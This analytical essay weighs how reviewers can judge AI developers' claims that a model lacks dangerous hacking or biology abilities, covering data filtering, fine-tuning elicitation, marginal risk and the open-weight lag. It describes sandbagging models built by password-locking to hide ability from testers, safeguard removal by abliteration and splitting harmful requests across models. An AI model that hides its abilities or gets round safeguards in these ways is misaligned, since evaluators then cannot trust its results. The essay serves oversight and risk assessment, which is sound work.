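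To fine-tune on the task, A collects worked solutions to some of the problems, trains the model on them, and tests it on problems outside the training set. Keeping the two sets apart is essential. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single successful game of tic-tac-toe, in most cases their scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could repeat that game.

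How fast the score rises during fine-tuning is as informative as how far it rises. A model that already has a skill needs few examples to start using it, while a model that never learned the skill has to learn it from the fine-tuning data, which takes much longer. For example, when developers train a finished model to stop producing dangerous knowledge, its test scores fall, but an attacker can usually restore them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. So A should record the score after one example, ten, a hundred and so on. An early jump suggests that the model already had the skill, and a slow climb suggests that it is learning something new.

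The distinction matters less if attackers can fine-tune the model or might steal its weights, because a skill that a few weeks of training would add then counts against A's claim even if the model didn't have it before. It matters more if A allows no fine-tuning and protects the weights well, since only the skills the model already has are then relevant.

Fine-tuning can also miss a capability. Nobody can write a worked solution for an attack that has never been carried out, and training on short exercises may not help with a task that requires hundreds of actions in the right order. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, its score on the hardest set changed by no more than the margin of error. Most of its failures were general, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches, and a better scaffold might have fixed some of them. Testing therefore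 needs to combine fine-tuning with the best available tools, since a model that gains from neither alone might gain from both.

### What a real lack looks like

A model can be as capable as its peers in general and still lack one dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data and training models from scratch on the rest.

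*Deep Ignorance* filtered training data using a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. Its strong filter discarded every training document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A gentler version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which decided which to discard. Even with the classifier used throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between them should come mainly from the filtering.

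To measure dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and bioweapons that stand in for more harmful knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together and measured the probability it assigned to each one.

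| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Dangerous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

A comparator analysis based on the general tests would have predicted nearly the same biology score for both models. The filtered model scored well below that, and better prompting would not have closed the gap if the model lacked the knowledge. The result is weaker on the multiple-choice version, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered one still scored 10 points above, perhaps because it could rule out implausible options.

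The filtered models were also slow to learn dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on text about it for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and the models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models made to forget the material after training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the researchers concede that an attacker could easily keep going. They think getting good data would be harder, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

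A model that lacks knowledge may still be able to use it when it is supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages, so a reviewer who hears that a developer filtered its data should ask whether the low score came from a test with or without search. This is somewhat reassuring because an attacker with the same search tool could find the passage without the model.

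The models were also small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and weren't competitive with other open models of their size. In a follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect changes with scale. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They blocked learning from the individual tokens that a classifier marked as medical, rather than discarding whole documents. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other non-medical subjects.

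Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as lost compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

Their fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. Restoring medical ability to the largest document-filtered model took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring it to a model that had gone through a forgetting procedure, compared with 13 times as many for the best form of token filtering. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and forgetting methods, so the discrepancy is hard to explain, but it means that filtering could be anything from a modest obstacle to a large one for someone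 trying to restore a capability. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) went further and trained a model to get worse at medical text during the main training phase. At one billion parameters, undoing this took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone.

It is uncertain whether any of this holds for the models companies deploy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the largest model Rathi and Radford trained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the success of filtering may depend on how developers carry it out, and leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more of it. Large models may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. For specialised biology models, where filtering is already common, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation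 Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover the missing abilities through fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) revisited the question for protein models and described it as still open.

Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer could leave out descriptions of exploits, but not programming, networking and debugging, because the model needs them for ordinary work. Attackers use many of the same skills. Company A therefore can't use the biology results to explain why its model scores lower than its peers on a hacking test.

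Developers more often explain a shortfall by saying they put less emphasis on the subject in training. There is little evidence for this explanation. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general scores but no such cut. This single comparison between two models from one company suggests a moderate reduction may have no visible effect. A developer that gives this explanation should state what it removed and how much, and ideally show results from a smaller model trained with and without the reduction. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data but none had given these details.

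### What sandbagging detection has achieved

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest to see whether testers could catch a model that underperforms on purpose. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests.

The red team created two sandbaggers by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a particular password. The password lets the red team prove that the model still has the ability. Both models started as Llama-3.3-70B and learned to imitate the answers of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar imitated them on almost every test. Oak imitated them only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed at its full ability. The other three models did not sandbag, though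 the red team had given two of them strange habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

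Parameter count can be a misleading basis for comparing models. The red team made the honest model Yew by padding a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with layers that do nothing, so that it appeared to have many more parameters. The blue team expected the models it was testing to be stronger than its 8B reference model, and put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. That number is probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers. A reviewer who predicted Yew's score from its parameter count would find a large shortfall even though Yew wasn't hiding any ability.

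Reading transcripts didn't help with Cedar, because it made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. The blue team had trained its probes to recognise dishonest statements, and they gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives in an honest model and failed on Oak, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes still vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

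Fine-tuning on a single correct solution to the test in question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. For Oak, the researchers confirmed this only after the contest, because the blue team had run out of time to train models on hacking tasks. Training the models not to refuse did not help, and training on a different kind of task helped with Cedar but not with Oak. So A would need to fine-tune on hacking tasks, which are among the most laborious to set up.

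Fine-tuning was better at bringing out hidden ability than at showing that a model had hidden it. One honest model gained ten points on a set of science questions after training on one solution, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges, although the password alone raised its score by only 13. A reviewer who treated the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability by a factor of nearly three.

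The contest had one blue team and ten models, counting those from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often detection succeeds. Taylor and colleagues also caution that hidden ability may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms for its own reasons. Later work has not changed these conclusions much. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with access to the weights can already bring out hidden ability through fine-tuning, and warns that a bad actor could use the paper's methods to build sandbagging that resists them.

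Comparison with peer models would probably have caught Oak more easily than Cedar. Oak did normally on general tests and badly on hacking, so its hacking score would have looked low for its general index. Cedar did badly on nearly everything, so both its general index and its hacking score would have been low, with little or no gap between them. The contest didn't test this because its rules barred the blue team from comparing the suspect models with one another.

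A fine-tuned score of 60 would refute the inability claim whether the low score came from sandbagging or from poor elicitation. The cause still matters for the rest of A's safety case, because if the model deliberately hid one ability, A can no longer take its other test results at face value.

### What open-weight models add

Outside reviewers usually have to trust that company A tried hard enough to raise its closed model's score, because only A can fine-tune that model freely. But they can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, measure how much a given amount of effort adds to its score, and use the result to estimate how much higher A's model could have scored with more effort.

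Suppose three open-weight models with general index scores close to that of A's model score 31, 36 and 44 under A's original method (all numbers invented). Testers then add better tools, a larger token budget and fine-tuning, and the scores rise to 40, 51 and 52. The gains are 9, 15 and 8 points, or about 11 on average. Adding the average gain to the 38 that A's model scored gives about 49, and adding the largest gives 53. On this evidence, full effort would probably not raise A's model to 60, but it would bring the model close enough that A should leave a margin for further improvements.

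Applying the open-weight models' gains to A's model is unsound if those models had room to improve that A's model doesn't have. If the gains came from removing refusals and A had already tested a version that doesn't refuse, they shouldn't carry over. The same is true of gains from a browser or a longer time limit that A's test already included. Earlier training also matters. Wallace and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss gained little from extra hacking practice because OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. An open-weight model without that training might gain a great deal, and a reviewer who applied its gain to a closed model with plenty of agent training would overestimate the closed model.

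The estimate could also be too low. A's model might have more latent ability than the open-weight models because it is larger or saw more programming text, and A might have put less work into drawing it out. A also has its own training software and private data, so outsiders' gains on an open-weight model could be smaller than the gains A would get with the same effort. Gains in one field are poor evidence about another, so the three models' improvement at hacking is little help in predicting what full effort would add on a biology test, especially if one of the developers had filtered its biology data.

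A can also run its own fine-tuning procedure on open-weight models as a control, even if they don't resemble its own model. If independent testers got gains of 8 to 15 points and A's engineers get two, the engineers' procedure is weak, and a small gain on A's own model is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models, and Taylor and colleagues released their sandbagging models. Because reviewers know which of these models have the ability, a team can practise on them and record how often its procedure gives the right answer. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but error rates measured on them would be a better starting point than a guess.

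### The worked example, continued

The other half of the calculation combines the prediction from comparators with A's own results. All the likelihoods below are invented.

Before considering A's own test, the chance that its model has a true score of 60 or more was 13% with the original seven comparators. It was 31% after a rival with a general index of only 149 scored 67. Bayes' rule updates such a figure most easily in the form of odds:

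odds after the result = odds before × P(result | true score 60 or more) / P(result | true score below 60)

Suppose a measured score of about 38 is four times as likely if the true score is below 60 than if it is 60 or higher. A 31% chance is odds of 0.31 / 0.69, or about 0.45. Dividing by four gives 0.112, or a chance of about 10%. The 13% falls to about 4% in the same way. The earlier calculation gave 12% rather than 10% because it used only the fact that A's model had failed. The score is slightly more informative, since a model that could reach 60 would more often miss it narrowly than by 22 points.

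A then fine-tunes the model on worked solutions to other hacking tasks, and its score rises only to 42. To judge this, the reviewer needs to know how often such a small gain would occur in each case:

1. **If the model lacks the capability.** The reviewer expects a gain this small 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, fine-tuning would teach it noticeably more, though not enough to reach 60.
2. **If the model has the capability.** Something must have hidden it in the original test. The reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that it was refusals or poor elicitation, in which case fine-tuning would fail to bring it out 15% of the time. There is a 20% chance that it was sandbagging, in which case fine-tuning would fail 40% of the time. Together, that is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.20.
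3. **The update.** The small gain is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 times likelier if the model lacks the capability. Dividing the odds of 0.112 by 4.5 gives 0.025, or a chance of about 2.4%.

| | Seven comparators | With the rival at index 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from comparators alone | 13% | 31% |
| After A's measured score of 38 | 4% | 10% |
| After fine-tuning raises it only to 42 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

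The news about the rival multiplied the chance that A's claim was wrong by about 2.4, to 10%. A's own tests then lowered that chance by more than the news had raised it, but it is still about three times what it would have been if A had run the same tests without the news.

The result depends moderately on how likely the reviewer thinks sandbagging is, and more on whether the tests are independent. If sandbagging were as likely as all the other ways of hiding the ability combined, fine-tuning would fail 27.5% of the time instead of 20%, and the final chance would be 3.3%. But A's engineers ran both tests, with the same tools and perhaps the same blind spots. If a poor scaffold held the model back in the original test, it probably held back the fine-tuned version too. The small gain might then be only twice as likely if the model lacks the capability as if it has it, and the final chance would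 be about 5%. The best way to lower it further would be a test that could fail for different reasons, such as B's engineers running A's model with their own scaffold.

Suppose fine-tuning had raised the score to 54, and that this result is twice as likely for a model that has the capability as for one that lacks it. The chance that the model has the capability would have risen from 10% to 18%, and A would have had reason to keep training until the score stopped rising. A score of 60 on tasks the model hadn't trained on would have shown that it has the capability.

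## Judging what an inability claim is worth once others have the capability

Suppose company A has run all these tests, and the chance that its model can carry out the attack is down to about 2%. Meanwhile company B sells a model that can do it, and a third company has put the weights of another one online. A's claim that its model can't is almost certainly true. But the attackers A worried about no longer need A's model, so its inability to help them protects the public less than it did when A first made the claim.

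### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk, such as the chance that somebody uses AI to shut down a hospital network this year. Marginal risk is the change in risk relative to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why companies increasingly measure marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence about their absolute probability, but comparing two situations can be informative even when both probabilities are uncertain.

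The baseline could be a human doing the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025) reduce the choice to two types in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant.

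The choice can greatly change the answer. Suppose a technical non-expert succeeds at a certain attack in 1% of attempts with 2023 tools, 4% with the best models other companies now offer, and 5% with A's model (all numbers invented). The absolute risk per attempt with A's model is 5%. Its marginal risk is four percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and one point against the post-AI baseline.

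*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for those it creates, such as a rogue AI. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It asks whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models, since including them would let the company's last release help its next one look safe.

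Other safety-critical industries mostly avoid this problem. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they use fixed criteria to judge the risk that remains after protections, and their baseline is stable. A post-AI baseline moves whenever someone releases a stronger model.

### Three effects of a rival's success

When B's model shows the ability, A's claim that its own model lacks it becomes less credible, because the two models are similar. In the last worked example, the news raised the chance that A was wrong from 4% to 10%, and further tests lowered it again. Whether A is wrong is a question of evidence that more testing can settle.

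The claim also protects the public less, and more tests of A's model can't change that.

The third effect depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose A had claimed that its model raises a non-expert's chance of success by no more than two percentage points over existing tools. In March, the chance was 1% with existing tools and 5% with A's model, so the claim was false. In August, a rival released a model that raised the chance with existing tools to 4%. The claim became true, although A's model had not changed and still gave a non-expert attacker a 5% chance.

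| What A claims | What changes when a rival's model shows the ability |
|---|---|
| "Our model can't do this" | The claim is less credible until A retests, but no more or less true |
| "Our model adds little to internet search" | The same |
| "Our model adds little to the tools already available" | The claim is easier to satisfy, even if A's model can do more than A thought |

A reviewer who hears that a claim "still holds" after a rival's release should therefore check which of these kinds of claim it is. The last kind can become extreme. Meta's framework of February 2025 counted a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that model. On a literal reading, if two models each made the same attack possible, neither would count as critical, because the attack could occur with the other.

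### The case for relaxing protections

People in nuclear energy and transport use marginal risk too. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. In AI the idea spread through the debate about open-weight models, to which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues contributed *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Companies now also apply it to their own closed models. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

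1. A protection is worth the harm it prevents, which is the harm that would happen without it minus the harm that happens with it.
2. B's model would help an attacker as much as A's, and B's protections are weaker or absent.
3. An attacker whom A turns away will use B's model.
4. An attacker who has both models does no better than one who has only B's.
5. A's protections therefore prevent almost no harm.
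6. They do have costs. They take money and time, they block security staff who need the same skills as attackers, and they drive customers towards B, who is less careful.
7. A should therefore relax them.

The same reasoning applies to an inability claim. If steps 2 to 4 are true, A being wrong would have little effect, and A could reasonably spend its testing budget elsewhere.

Step 1 is hard to dispute as a way of judging a single protection, and there is some evidence for step 6. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Steps 2 to 4 are claims about facts companies seldom know.

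Step 2 is easiest to establish for an open-weight model, because A can download it, remove its safeguards and test it. For a closed rival, Williams and colleagues list several obstacles. B may keep some protections secret, and some, such as anything B did before release, don't show in the model's behaviour. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques. Since companies still struggle to measure how well their own safeguards work, they are unlikely to measure a competitor's reliably.

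How strong the evidence about B needs to be for a reviewer to accept it depends on what A will do in response. A should retest its own model even on weak evidence, because an exaggerated report does little damage if A only retests. But A should relax protections only on strong evidence, because an exaggerated report could lead it to drop protections that were still preventing harm.

### Will attackers switch?

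Williams and colleagues say A can match B's weaker protections without raising the total risk of misuse only if attackers know about B's model, can easily switch to it, and gain no advantage from using both models. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The argument also depends on the two models being equally capable.

**Attackers may not know about the rival model.** Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may use the best-known model rather than the riskiest. If developer A's model is famous and developer B's is obscure, relaxing A's protections helps people who would never have found B's model. In hacking, attackers are becoming better informed each month. Z.ai advertised that GLM-5.3 had solved 84.5% of CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and government and private testers then published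 their own results. Attackers are experimenting too. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Someone with a biology degree who wants to cause harm may know much less about which model is best for dangerous biology.

Price is no obstacle to switching models. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models oneself, however, takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the danger is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But they add that one skilled team can strip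 the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else.

Removing the safeguards doesn't seem difficult. Anthropic did it to GLM-5.3 with abliteration, a known technique that edits a model so that it refuses less often. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, the model still did most of its normal tasks afterward.

**No gain from combining models.** Models have different strengths, so an attacker might do better with two than with either alone. For example, an attacker could split a harmful request, giving the difficult parts that look harmless to a strong closed model and the openly malicious parts to a weaker model without safeguards. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of AISI's 32-step attack. If A's model could help with step 12, an attacker might use A's model for that step and GLM-5.2 for the rest. Low prices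 make this more attractive, especially for long, repetitive stretches.

An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack and can't do it without a capable model. Sixty of them will use B's unprotected model. The other 40 won't, because they haven't heard of it, can't run it or don't trust it. Each person with one capable model succeeds 1% of the time.

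| Which models lack protections | People with a capable model | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only B's | 60 | 0.6 |
| Both, with no gain from combining them | up to 100 | up to 1.0 |
| Both, with a 1.5% success rate for the 60 who can use both | up to 100 | up to 1.3 |

Removing A's protections could add as many as 40 attackers, though some of the 40 might not use A's model either. Without B's model, it could have added 100. The marginal-risk argument is therefore right that B's release made A's protections less valuable, here by 60%, but wrong that it made them worthless. If having both models also helps the 60 attackers who already use B's, removing A's protections could more than double the expected attacks.

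The result depends on the figure of 40, which A can't get from any capability test. Williams and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks don't explain how the companies would carry out such an assessment.

### Accidents and loss of control

The risk of accidents depends little on what other companies offer. A model that gives bad medical advice or worsens a user's mental illness harms the people who talk to it, and most of them weren't looking for a dangerous model. If company A relaxes its protections because company B has weak ones, A's users are exposed as well as B's, and total harm rises with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues expect the same of structural risks, which come from the way AI changes institutions and incentives.

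The argument is weaker still for risks from models that act on their own. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, if the risks are independent. The second model adds less risk if both could fail because of the same flaw in a shared training method, and more if escaped models could exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

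Marginal risk can also look smallest when the existing risk is highest. Suppose four companies each run a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The total chance is about 94%. A fifth company with an equally dangerous system raises it to about 97%, so its marginal risk is only about three percentage points.

An inability claim about autonomy or AI research keeps most of its value when a rival gains the ability. If developer A's model can't do AI research without people, A doesn't have to worry about that model improving its successor unsupervised, even if developer B's model could. A claim about hacking or weapons loses more of its value, because an attacker can use someone else's model instead of A's.

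### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what the release would add. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one from scratch. They acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and then train it to be as dangerous as possible, a process they call malicious fine-tuning.

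For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it biology questions from public and internal sources. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the trained model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions and, for biology, also with three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

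| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Questions on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
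| SecureBio's four outside tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not tested |

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss fell short of the High threshold in absolute terms, because even after malicious fine-tuning it was mostly weaker than o3, which was itself below High. In marginal terms, it concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. Both conclusions contributed to the decision to release the model.

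The study helps a reviewer by keeping these conclusions separate, because they can fail for different reasons. The absolute conclusion depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3. SecureBio's tests also support it less strongly than OpenAI's do, since they put the fine-tuned model about level with o3 instead of below it. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the margin below that level may not have been wide.

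Wallace and colleagues' conclusion about marginal risk probably errs on the side of caution. They maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three Chinese models, so the real difference was probably smaller than the table suggests. But they didn't compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models on hacking. They also compared only test scores, and acknowledged that models may differ in ways that scores miss, such as how easy they are to run or adapt. How well known a model is also matters, and OpenAI is better known than most companies that release weights.

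The study also shows how much a post-AI baseline depends on timing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its tests. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few months earlier, there would have been fewer rival models to compare it with, and it might have looked like a bigger step. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could each add little but together take the frontier to High or Critical. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

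### How far behind open-weight models are now

A developer repeating the study today would have to compare its model with much stronger ones. In 2025, no version of gpt-oss got through any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints, and neither did o3. The newest open-weight models can build working attacks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, on which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws in the Chrome browser into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have found similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into attacks before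 users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

If OpenAI released gpt-oss now, its marginal hacking risk relative to other open-weight models would be close to zero, because other developers have released more dangerous ones.

AISI and Epoch AI both estimated the hacking lag by looking for the date when the best closed models reached the open-weight model's level.

| | AISI, July 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
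|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.3 |
| Tests | 70 short tasks, and simulated attacks of many steps | An index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks |
| Lag | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Main limits | Little effort to get the best from the open-weight models, and few long attacks | One model, and an average over many kinds of hacking |

AISI's short tasks ranged in difficulty from 18 that a technical non-expert could solve to eight that required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at all four difficulty levels, and the comparison gave the same result when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of 96 tasks. For the long attacks, AISI averaged ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. It treats the longer lag on these attacks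 as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks to run them on than it has short tasks.

The headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was about five months behind on short tasks but more than seven behind on the long attack. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adapt its tools to them. Someone who spent a few weeks adapting the tools might find a shorter lag.

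The two estimates come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October. The lag also depends on the skill. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so Epoch AI's estimate puts it level with the best closed models of about January or February. Yet GLM-5.3 did about as well on Anthropic's exploit-writing test as Claude Mythos Preview, which was only four months older. Irregular's results for long attacks suggest a longer lag. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months earlier, in December 2025.

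An open-weight model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. On AISI's 32-step attack, the leading American models got more than twice as far as GLM-5.2 on average. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Uren's June newsletter, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), was therefore premature in arguing that nobody can any longer reserve strong hacking abilities for well-meaning users because open-weight models have closed the gap. By autumn Uren's argument was closer to the truth, at least for writing exploits.

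None of this establishes a lag for biology. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, and Epoch AI's four-month lag is for general ability, which combines many skills. A company that has claimed its model can't help design a new pathogen should not assume that open-weight models will have that ability in six months, or that they don't have it already.

### What a lag tells a company about its own claim

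The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a closed model's safeguards, or its inability to do something, will matter. Suppose developer A releases a model in March that can't carry out a certain attack. In June, developer B has a closed model that can, and B's safeguards hold. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the first open-weight model that can carry out the attack should appear between October and January.

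A's inability claim loses value in stages. Until June, no attacker can get this help from any model. From June until the open-weight model appears, an attacker has to get past B's safeguards to get it, so A's claim is still worth a lot. After that, attackers who can run the open-weight model don't need A's model or B's, and A's claim matters mainly for people who can't or won't switch.

The same calculation applies if A's model has the ability and A relies on safeguards. If A was first, it has four to seven months before anyone offers an unprotected equivalent. If B's closed model got there three months earlier, A has one to four months. By this reckoning, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September 2026, between January and April 2027, and could then take over a hardened network like Zero Energy from the inside.

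That date is a guess. AISI said its July results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models could take longer to catch up on long attacks, or catch up faster than average on a particular skill, as GLM-5.3 did with exploits. Misuse risk depends on when the first open-weight model gets the ability, so a company planning its protections should use the short end of the range.

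The answer also depends on the attacker. For a professional team, the lag ends when the weights are released, but a model with trillions of parameters doesn't run on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. So a person working alone, without a rented server or an account with a hosting company, might have to wait several months longer than a professional team.

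UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. A's protections are therefore valuable even if they delay attackers by only five months, provided defenders use that time. Defenders have to install the repairs as well as write them, since Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that publishing a fix can reveal to attackers where the flaw is.

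Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so A's protections don't regain the value they lost to it. B, whose model is closed, can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model at any time. If A relaxed its protections because B's were weak, and B then strengthens its own, A's model becomes the easiest one to misuse. Weak safeguards on a closed rival are therefore a poor reason to relax protections permanently.

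### Small steps and a moving baseline

The most serious objection to post-AI baselines is that small increases in risk compound over many releases. Suppose each new model raises the risk of some attack by 7% over the previous one, and each developer judges that a small increase. After ten releases the risk has nearly doubled (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97), though no developer reported an increase of more than 7%. If five companies each release two models a year, this takes one year.

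Alaga and Chen describe the same problem, in which every model can look acceptable compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline would expose it. If the companies had agreed to act once risk was 50% above the pre-AI level, the sixth release would have reached the limit. The companies would also need a rough estimate of the absolute risk, because a doubling matters more if the risk was substantial to begin with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks.

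Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem and add a faster version, in which every company may match the weakest protections in the industry, so one careless company sets the standard for all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises a concern about companies that look ahead, each behaving recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Such reasoning would be unacceptable in most industries. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

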